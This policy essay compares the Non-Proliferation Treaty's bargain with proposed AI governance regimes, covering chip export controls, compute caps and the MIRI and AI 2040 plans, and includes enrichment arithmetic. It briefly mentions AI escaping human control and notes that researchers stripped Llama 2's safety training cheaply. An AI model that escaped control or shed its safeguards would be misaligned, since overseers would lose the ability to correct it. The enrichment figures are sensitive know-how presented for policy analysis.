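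Ford reads Article VI more narrowly, as a duty to negotiate but not to reach an agreement, and regards non-proliferation as the treaty's central purpose. The drafting history supports Ford on the content of Article VI, since the superpowers refused the specific measures that other states proposed. But it supports Joyner on the treaty's purpose, since the UN had asked for a balance of obligations before states agreed on a text. Reif adds that the non-nuclear states would hardly have made the treaty permanent in 1995 if the nuclear-armed states had denied any duty to disarm. The disarmament promise could therefore have helped win signatures even though it was too vague to enforce.

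Sokolski objects to the idea of equal pillars for a different reason. He argues that the treaty combines two theories of what makes nuclear weapons dangerous. If the danger lies in their spread to new states, as Aiken thought, every country gains from a ban, and nobody needs compensation for accepting one. By the mid-1960s many delegates had come to fear the superpowers' arms race more. The theory of "finite deterrence" influenced them. It held that a small state with a few bombs can deter a large one by threatening its main cities. If that is right, a small state has good reason to want the bomb, and can expect something in return for going without it. Sokolski traces Articles I to III to the fear of spread, and Articles IV to VI, along with the easy right of withdrawal, to the fear of the arms race.

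The choice between these theories affects how much technology a member can claim. The Dutch delegate argued in 1968 that suppliers could not refuse help to a state under inspection until it was clearly established that the help would be used for weapons. Sokolski replies that some activities, such as making plutonium fuel, are so close to bomb-making that inspectors might not detect a diversion in time, and that helping with them may therefore conflict with Article I. In a study of May 1968, the State Department already expected that under the treaty a number of countries would become able to explode a bomb within a year of withdrawing.

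Sokolski is persuasive about the danger of an unlimited right to technology, but less persuasive about the contradiction. A government can believe that the spread of nuclear weapons would harm everyone, itself included, and still hold out for better terms before agreeing to help prevent proliferation. Sweden did this throughout the 1960s, pressing for disarmament while keeping its own nuclear option open. It eventually joined the treaty without getting the package it had asked for.

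## Proposals for an AI version of the bargain

Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, suggested that a "grand bargain for AI" could include a cap on computing power, export controls on sensitive components, transparency, and a roadmap for sharing the benefits. His summary of the nuclear bargain covers peaceful technology and the renunciation of weapons but omits disarmament. Several of the longer proposals also leave out disarmament, while others replace it with measures such as safety laws for the leading countries' own companies or a ban that binds everyone. The proposals also differ on who may keep building the most dangerous systems, who checks compliance, and what happens to countries that stay out.

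### What the nuclear comparison is for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that use nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. It sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Proposals modelled on the NPT belong mostly to the second and third groups.

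Critics usually object that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear bombs are one class of weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the research, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences, but thinks the objection overlooks the ways many writers use the analogy. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, to describe competition between states. Others look for mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that an AI plan with the same effect would fail too. Still others use the 1940s to show that governments once took drastic ideas seriously. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology, so the analogy can be worth studying even if it supplies no template.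 Learning that a nuclear rule would not work for AI is also useful.

Hatz's sample probably makes the analogy look somewhat more useful than it is. She left out works that drew no recommendations from the nuclear case, so it was unlikely to include writers who saw nothing to learn from it. Her defence also offers little support for proposals that copy a nuclear rule. A proposal that treats chips the way the NPT treats uranium depends heavily on whether exporters can withhold chips as effectively.

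### Chips in return for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from Eisenhower's speech. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, argues that the United States and its democratic allies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips and should use this position while they have it. He proposes that they found an agreement, open to most states, whose members make three commitments.

The first is to regulate frontier AI at home. Members would apply common standards aimed only at preventing catastrophes, such as someone making a biological weapon with a model's help or an AI agent escaping human control. Each country could treat models without dangerous capabilities as it liked. Clear rules would determine whether and how a company may deploy a dangerous model. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing.

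The second commitment would require the states that gain most from frontier AI to share the benefits with others, especially members in the Global South, through anything from subsidised use of models to cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in setting the terms. He notes that some of these states think the IAEA's assistance programmes have fallen short of their aspirations, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

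The third is non-proliferation. Members would keep high-risk systems from non-members by guarding model weights against theft and coordinating export controls on chips, cloud computing and the most dangerous weights. They might also build mechanisms into exported chips to block certain uses.

The three commitments support one another. Regulation burdens a country, and the shared benefits compensate it. Non-proliferation keeps non-members from using looser rules to attract companies. A member that broke its promises would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

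O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. In his plan, a central organisation would issue standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect or evaluate members, and members would also evaluate one another, as happens in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would supplement this with intelligence and diplomatic pressure.

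Unlike the NPT, *Chips for Peace* has no separate class of members with lighter duties. The United States would have to regulate its own companies from the start, whereas the NPT never required the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. But American companies could go on building frontier models, and O'Keefe does not ask their government to give up its lead. The duty to regulate serves the purpose that the disarmament promise in Article VI was meant to serve in the NPT. It is firmer than Article VI in one respect, because other members can see whether a country has passed a law. But a state may be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion, and would be even more reluctant to restrict its own military programme. O'Keefe concedes that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development.

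He also warns that a member could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received, so the help has to be generous but hard to keep after leaving. China is the largest question he leaves open. He expects the agreement to be seriously weakened if Chinese firms learn to make advanced chips without foreign equipment and China has not joined.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) turns a similar idea into a specific trade rule. Belfield would set up the inspectors first, just as the IAEA was set up more than a decade before the NPT. Governments would build an International AI Agency out of the AI safety institutes that several of them had founded. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology and monitor its use. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and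 the European Commission have since called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state unless the agency had certified its system of frontier regulation. He models this on the export rule in Article III of the NPT. A state that lost its supply could regain it by meeting the agency's standards.

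Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and a registry records each transfer from the factory to the data centre. Reports from six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. The registry becomes a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder of a missing chip has to answer for it. Auditors check a random selection of suppliers and data centres.
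3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips. These might confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips a user can link together, or switch a chip off unless it regularly receives a signed permit.
4. Members withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The random audits in the second phase would work because a frontier training run needs so many chips. Suppose auditors check one chip in a hundred (an invented rate) and always notice if a chip they check is missing. Someone who diverts 10 chips has about a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.99¹⁰), but for 1,000 chips the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). This is the reasoning behind Belfield's view that auditors could ignore small thefts and still catch a large one.

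He adds that the threat would have force because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a state could not stockpile chips and then ignore the rules. However, Belfield says the scheme would be much less attractive if developers found ways to do without large training runs. Horowitz and Kahn go further, arguing in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has no true equivalent of enriched uranium.

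Importing countries gain less from this than it seems. The first three phases mainly tighten export controls. In the fourth, a certified state gains the right to buy chips it could have bought freely before the controls existed. Belfield expects countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent this, and acknowledges that people may attack the agreement, like the NPT, for dividing the world unfairly. He replies that the export controls introduced in October 2022 already cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would give it a way to regain them. This is a fair point about the rule, but Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, so Beijing would have to seek certification from a body run by its rivals.

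Belfield would prefer that a joint project of the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies build the most advanced systems. He presents this project as a separate institution, so governments could adopt the chip rule without it. If they adopted both, his plan would closely resemble the NPT, because a small group would be entitled to do the dangerous work and everyone else would be subject to inspection.

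### Access to markets

A state that needs no foreign chips can still lose export markets by staying outside an agreement. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (in practice, countries) whose rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Each government would supervise its own companies. Other states would enforce the standard by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised hardware to those jurisdictions.

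Members might have to adopt both bans to be certified themselves. Each new member would then raise the cost of staying out. If members accounted for 30 per cent of the world market for a country's AI-related exports, that country would lose 30 per cent of its customers by refusing certification, and 70 per cent if the members' share grew to 70 per cent. The scheme would therefore need a few large economies to join early on for other reasons.

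Trager and colleagues based their proposal on the organisations that oversee civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force. Belfield considers it the proposal most similar to his own proposed agency, but points out that no non-proliferation regime supports any of those three bodies. His agency would monitor particular companies and data centres, and might inspect them itself, though he regards the two designs as points on a spectrum.

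In the inequality from the previous section, the proposals by O'Keefe and Belfield would mostly increase *b*, the benefits of membership, while the one by Trager and colleagues would increase *qd*, the expected penalty for refusing. The chance of being caught, *q*, would be close to one for a state that openly declined certification. Certification also avoids the NPT's two classes of state, because any certified country may develop frontier AI under the common rules. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not constrain a government that builds a dangerous system for its armed forces and never sells anything made with it.

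### A club of major powers

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) focus mainly on military use. They examine a design they call "NPT+", in which a few major powers keep the most advanced AI and prevent others from getting it. The design combines a non-proliferation regime that limits the number of developers, agreements or norms that govern how those developers use the technology, and economic help to compensate the countries that go without. This help could include access to models over the internet.

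Under the norms of use, which are the "plus", club members would promise each other to be careful but would not have to reduce their capabilities or admit inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a practical advantage because major powers resist agreements that limit them and readily support ones that protect their position. Monitoring goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. Cheating does less damage too, since the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

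Such a regime would still take constant effort to maintain. The excluded countries would press for better terms, and companies inside the club would want to sell to them. This pressure grows as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, Western countries replaced their strict joint controls on exports to the Soviet bloc with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Major powers might also make exceptions for their friends, as the United States did for Pakistan. And a country that received some computing power, but not enough to keep up, might cut corners on safety to catch up.

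Emery-Xu and colleagues think the choice depends on three unknowns. The first is whether people can enjoy the benefits of AI without having the dangerous technology or its inputs. If the ordinary economy and the most dangerous models depend on the same chips, few countries will accept restrictions on those chips. The second is whether AI will make it easy to cause mass destruction with no defence against it. If it does, limiting who has it becomes urgent. The third is whether developers will keep having reasons to take risks. Once the superpowers could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, additional warheads added little, which helped them agree on reductions. AI might also reach a point where further advances add little, or each advance might bring a new reason to race.

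A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the plateau. Suppose each frontier developer has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With 20 developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Limiting the number of developers to three reduces it to about 3 per cent. Over thirty years, however, even three developers have a 60 per cent chance of causing at least one. If the risk per developer instead halves every year as safety methods improve, the chance that three developers ever cause a catastrophe is only about 6 per cent. Non-proliferation is therefore enough if the risk keeps falling in this way, but only delays a catastrophe if the risk stays constant.

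NPT+ is deliberately unequal, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say a stratified international system is probably unavoidable under it. Their club resembles the superpower cartel that Coe and Vaynman found behind the NPT. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) explicitly suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Its contributors consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AI with human-level general abilities.

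### Staying ahead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also compared his plan to Atoms for Peace. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, develop powerful AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei hoped this would eventually isolate the remaining adversaries and make accepting the offer better for them than continuing to compete.

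This is an exchange, but the coalition wants political alignment from its partners more than safety measures, and it accepts no limit on its own systems. The proposal has counterparts to the NPT's non-proliferation commitments and the benefits of peaceful use, but not to Article VI. Anthropic has since made a similar case for keeping the lead, arguing that democracies have more computing power than their rivals and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

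The obvious difficulty with Amodei's plan is that China would have to accept permanent inferiority. In the history that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues write that the Baruch Plan failed because it looked like a way to keep American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Amodei's plan is closer to the Baruch Plan. It might still work on countries that have no hope of leading in AI, since they would give up little by joining.

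The non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses a different threat, that hackers and terrorists will get hold of AI that can attack computer systems or help design a virus. Hatz lists its measures as security for chips, protection of model weights, and technical safeguards against misuse. Like the NPT's rules on exports, these would deny dangerous inputs to people who should not have them. Rival governments could cooperate on these measures without trusting each other very far, because none of them wants terrorists to have these systems. But terrorists are not parties to a bargain, and this part of the strategy relies on denying access rather than offering benefits in exchange for restraint. Between the major powers, restraint would come from each side's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects.

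### One rule for everyone

Under other proposals, no one would keep the dangerous capability. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit every party from developing, possessing or using AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but regulated. The treaty would also ban human-level and superhuman AI, however little computation it took. Parties could lift the moratorium if an international agency found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

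Miotti used the NPT as one of his models, and Article IX of his draft echoes the disarmament clause by committing parties to "pursue in good faith negotiations on effective measures" against an AI arms race. Yet the draft almost reverses the NPT's priorities. The NPT set deadlines for inspection but only required negotiations on disarmament. Miotti's treaty limits the leading states immediately, while the parties promise to negotiate the creation of an inspecting agency. Until it exists, they report their own large concentrations of chips. The promise to spread the benefits of safe AI is as vague as the NPT's Article IV, and the draft has no specific trade penalty for countries that refuse to join.

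Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed a more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably escape human control, so they want to postpone it, potentially for decades. Like Miotti, they would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and people could keep using existing models.

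A coalition led by the United States and China would locate the world's AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. An executive council, at first only these two countries, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate verification, but each of the two could also rely on its own intelligence services. The same limit would apply to all countries, although the United States and China would have far more say over it. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow, and would encourage them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Against states that refused, the coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt their projects if necessary.

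They insist on a worldwide ban because partial ones would not last. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-China deal without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, exceeded it fourfold, taking about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The cap would also have to keep falling, because developers learn to get more from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken 32 times as much, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Belfield's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4. Miotti therefore has the parties review the cap at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms to slow these efficiency gains. Al Ramiah,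 Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest adjusting a similar cap whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best.

The political objection to these treaties is more serious than the technical one. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers verifiably giving up developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers did ban biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons to rely on, the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it.

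Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They hope governments will come to see superintelligence as a danger to whoever builds it. This would make *w*, the value of the forbidden capability in the inequality, negative. A government that believed this would hold back without being offered anything in return, and would mainly need assurance that its rivals were holding back too. The precedents would then be less relevant, since no nuclear power thought its own weapons would act against it. But if even one major government remained unconvinced, the objection would apply in full.

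### Letting others catch up

The NPT fixed the list of nuclear-weapon states as of 1967. "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would do nearly the opposite by letting companies in many countries reach the frontier. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and the world delays it until 2040. Without decisive action by the two governments, it would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that they recommend Plan A but do not predict it.

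Under Plan A, the leading companies and countries give up speed and secrecy. They make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies can catch up and outsiders can see what everyone is doing. In return, all of them accept limits on how fast they increase the capability of their systems. The plan is meant to prevent one small group from controlling the only superintelligent AI. It also calls for either side to be able to destroy the other's newest computing power if the deal collapses, so that nobody gains by breaking it.

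Countries that are behind would gain more from Plan A than from the other proposals, because they would get the methods themselves and not just the use of somebody else's model. Access to the methods is also the hardest benefit to withdraw. A country that had learned them could use them in a secret project, so Plan A relies more heavily than *Chips for Peace* on finding hidden data centres.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks that the plan takes political agreement for granted. He objects to the claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", and to putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia as though those countries had no say. He also doubts that vulnerable data centres would keep the peace. A government can wait if its nuclear forces would survive an attack, but the owner of a data centre that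 a rival could destroy at any moment might be tempted to strike first. This criticism applies more to the safeguards against collapse than to the sharing of research, which governments could try without those safeguards.

### The proposals compared

*Chips for Peace* most resembles the NPT as diplomats describe it, an exchange of technology for restraint. The MIRI draft is closer to how the NPT came about. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to agree first and then bring in other states, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s, but this time the prohibition would also apply to the two countries that agreed first.

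China's role is the main practical difference between the plans. O'Keefe leaves open whether China would join, Belfield expects it to be absent at first, and Amodei treats it as a rival to outcompete. The MIRI and AI Futures Project plans require China's participation.

| Proposal | Who holds back, and from what | What they get | Who keeps the dangerous capability | Who checks | What non-members lose |
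|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Non-nuclear-weapon states, from nuclear weapons | Civil nuclear cooperation and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Five nuclear-weapon states | IAEA | Nuclear supplies, unless they accept safeguards on them |
| O'Keefe: *Chips for Peace* | All members, from unsafe frontier AI | A share of the benefits | Regulated developers in member states | A central organisation, other members and national intelligence | Frontier chips, software and high-risk models |
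| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Importing states, from unregulated frontier AI | Advanced chips | Certified states, preferably through an allied project | International AI Agency | Large supplies of advanced chips |
| Trager and colleagues: certification | All certified states, from civilian AI below the standard | Access to members' markets | Any certified state | International AI Organization | Export markets and possibly hardware |
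| Emery-Xu and colleagues: NPT+ | States outside the club, from the most advanced AI; club members, from certain uses | Economic help and use of models | A few major powers | Mainly the major powers, by tracking goods | The restricted technology |
| Amodei: coalition of democracies | Partners and eventually adversaries, from competing with the coalition | The benefits of AI | The coalition | Not specified | Chips, equipment and the benefits of AI |
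| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: non-proliferation | States and companies, from letting dangerous AI reach rogue actors | Protection from terrorists and criminals | Major powers, which deter one another | Governments and companies | Rogue actors lose access to chips, weights and dangerous uses |
| Miotti: compute cap | Everyone, from training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Safety and a general promise of shared benefits | Nobody, unless an agency finds it safe | The parties, then an agency still to be negotiated | No specific penalty |
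| Scher and colleagues: MIRI draft | Everyone, from training above 10²⁴ FLOP and from some research | Safety, security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Nobody, until it is safe | A technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks | Chips and trade, and possibly the projects themselves |
| AI Futures Project: Plan A | All frontier developers, from secrecy and rapid scaling | Published research and a chance to catch up | Many companies in several countries, advancing slowly | Rival governments, helped by open research | The plan assumes worldwide participation |

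## Fissile material and AI chips as points of control

Most of the AI proposals assume that their sponsors can withhold something that other countries want and cannot easily make themselves. For nuclear weapons, that is *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. A state with the physicists, designs and missiles still cannot build a nuclear weapon without tens of kilograms of it. The AI proposals give the same role to advanced chips, which are the best candidate available and in some respects a better one than uranium. But anyone can copy the models trained on chips, and the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling.

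### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most power reactors use uranium *enriched* to about 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 93 per cent. As the physicist John Holdren (2026) explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in mass. It spins uranium gas in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very slightly and passes it on to the next, so a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them. Plutonium forms inside reactors, but extracting it from spent fuel takes a reprocessing plant, which Holdren considers harder to build and hide than an enrichment plant.

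Suppose a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and leaves *T* kilograms of depleted waste, known as tails. Write *f*, *p* and *t* for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium-235 disappears along the way, so

*F* = *P* × (*p* − *t*) / (*f* − *t*), and *T* = *F* − *P*

Engineers measure the sorting itself in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

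The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes richer in either isotope. The formula subtracts the value of what goes into the plant from the value of everything that comes out.

Holdren assumes that the feed is natural uranium and that the tails contain 0.3 per cent uranium-235. A kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent then takes 11.75 kilograms of feed and about 7.29 separative work units (SWU), calculated as 2.65 + 10.75 × 5.771 − 11.75 × 4.885. A kilogram enriched to 93 per cent takes 232 kilograms of feed and 202 SWU.

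If the plant starts with reactor fuel instead, it needs 19.7 kilograms of fuel and only 58 more SWU for each kilogram of bomb material. Making that fuel already took about 144 SWU, at 7.29 SWU per kilogram. So 71 per cent of the enrichment work for a bomb is done by the time the uranium is ready for a power station.

| Uranium-235 | Natural uranium per kg | SWU per kg | Share of the work to 93% already done |
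|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 11.75 kg | 7.3 | 71% |
| 20% | 49 kg | 39 | 90% |
| 60% | 149 kg | 127 | 97% |
| 93% (weapons) | 232 kg | 202 | 100% |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's infographic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) shows that most of the atoms removed to make weapons-grade uranium are already gone at 5 per cent enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others raises the uranium-235 share to 5 per cent. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 per cent, and removing just 27 more raises it to roughly weapons grade.

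Power stations also need far more enrichment than bombs do. By Holdren's figures, a large reactor uses 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges to enrich. The same centrifuges could make enough material each year for about 15 simple bombs, at 50 kilograms each, or about 30 of a more efficient design, at 25 kilograms each. Starting from reactor fuel, they could in theory make enough for one efficient bomb in under four days, using about a fortieth of the reactor's annual supply.

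Iran's plants were much smaller. Before the American strikes of June 2025, they could perform an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, too little for the country's single power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel. Even the lower capacity would have been enough to make about six bombs a year, each containing 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran also held 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Enriching all of it to 93 per cent would have taken only about 1,500 SWU, or nine days at the lower capacity.

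Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that "hard lines" separate peaceful from military nuclear technology, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. They are right about the power station, but the plant that makes its fuel could also make bomb material. West Germany, Japan and Italy insisted on a reading of Article IV that allows any member to build such a plant.

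The line is thin, but an inspector can measure it. Two laboratories that test the same sample should get the same result, whatever the owner intends to do with the uranium. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. Its *significant quantity*, the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Better bomb designs can use less material, but physics limits how much less, so these figures can remain useful for decades.

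### What makes chips governable

Developers of AI need chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that chips are the easiest of these to govern. Large collections of them are visible, and only around 140 data centres in 2023 were of the size that trained GPT-4. Chips can be counted, and their speeds are recorded. A seller can refuse a buyer, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. By contrast, nobody can control an algorithm once it has been published. The American government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

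The supply chain for AI chips also depends on unusually few companies. Belfield, who worked on the same study, compares it with the trade in nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, controls a list of items with both civil and nuclear-weapon uses, and each item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

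This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of chips as a point of control, because it sets the narrowest steps of chip production against a long list of nuclear equipment. According to World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, four companies had 99.8 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022, and Russia's Rosatom alone had 44 per cent. The industries differ more clearly in location, since the four big enrichers are Russian, Chinese and West European, whereas Belfield's chokepoints are all in the United States and allied countries. That makes a chip embargo easier to organise, and it gives China a reason to distrust any treaty that relies on one.

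A stronger advantage of chips is that a cheat would need a larger share of the world's supply. Before the strikes, Iran had between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, which was enough for several bombs a year. A country with 0.1 per cent of the world's AI chips would have some useful models but could not compete at the frontier. Controls on chips can therefore leak much more than controls on uranium before they fail.

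Sastry and colleagues point out another way in which the comparison with uranium is inexact. Chips do the processing, so they correspond to centrifuges, while the data correspond to uranium and the trained model to enriched uranium. But 25 kilograms of enriched uranium makes one bomb and is then used up, while a file of model weights can run on any number of machines at once. Nuclear exporters and inspectors can control both centrifuges and the enriched uranium they produce, whereas chip controls cover only the chips.

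Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Specialised models can be dangerous without being large. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it, and altering one can be cheap. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Developers may also learn to split a large training run among many small data centres, which would be harder to spot.

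### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University think these limits mean the nuclear model won't work for AI. In a June 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, they describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input, that it is far more general than nuclear technology, and that its strategic value grows incrementally.

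AI is a more general technology than nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in nearly every industry. But the chip proposals target only data-centre AI chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule about them can therefore leave phones, laptops and most software alone. It is harder for such a rule to separate good uses of a data centre from bad ones, since the machines that train a frontier model can also serve ordinary customers.

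Because AI chips have so many uses, access to them is a bigger inducement than access to nuclear power ever was. Many countries that joined the NPT had no use for a reactor, but almost every government today has a use for AI. For the same reason, a government will be more reluctant to let foreigners decide whether its economy can have the chips.

The objection about excludability is more damaging. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and they expect Chinese companies to master the missing technology eventually because the controls give them a strong incentive to do so. Belfield, writing nine months earlier, thought that smuggling was small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. They disagree less than it seems, because training a frontier model depends on how large a cluster a smuggler can assemble. An H100, the Nvidia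 chip that Sastry and colleagues use in their estimates, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at best, and perhaps 30 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days would take about 43,000 of them, and smuggling that many is possible but hard to hide.

A company without access to the best chips can also get around the controls without smuggling, by renting those chips abroad through the cloud or linking larger numbers of weaker chips that fall outside the rules. Klyman and Piliero add that Nvidia itself repeatedly found ways around the American controls. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the longer run, denying a country chips encourages it to build its own supply chain, after which the sponsors have nothing left to withhold. Nuclear exporters faced the same problem, which tends to arise when an embargo lasts long enough.

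Horowitz and Kahn argue that states have much less reason to want large stocks of controlled chips if a free model from a few months ago is good enough for most business, intelligence and logistics. The best evidence for this is that, although the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, the best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese and still only some months behind the leading closed ones.

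That last step goes too far, because a country that downloads the weights still needs chips to run them. Serving a popular model to all its users generally takes several times as much computation as training it did. Withholding chips can therefore limit how much AI a country uses, even when it cannot limit how good that AI is. This may be enough for a bargain, since an importer that wants AI throughout its hospitals and factories has a reason to accept conditions on chips, whatever models it can download.

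Horowitz and Kahn also judge chip controls by a standard that uranium controls did not meet. Despite decades of controls, Iran accumulated at least 20,000 centrifuges, and Pakistan and North Korea built bombs. Nuclear controls did delay determined states and make their programmes more expensive and easier to notice, and chip controls could be useful in the same way.

Horowitz and Kahn's last premise is that the strategic value of AI rises with its performance, as it does with aircraft carriers or engines. Even an old and crude atomic bomb, by contrast, transforms a country's position, so a state either has the nuclear advantage or lacks it. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

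If they are right, chip controls do not need to be perfect, because losing a few thousand chips only slightly narrows the gap between states, whereas losing one bomb's worth of uranium is a disaster. But because AI's value increases by degrees, it is harder to say what a state gives up by accepting limits. A state that renounces nuclear weapons knows what it has given up and can tell whether it is keeping its promise, whereas the terms of a promise to stay behind in AI change every year and may require the state to give up more each time.

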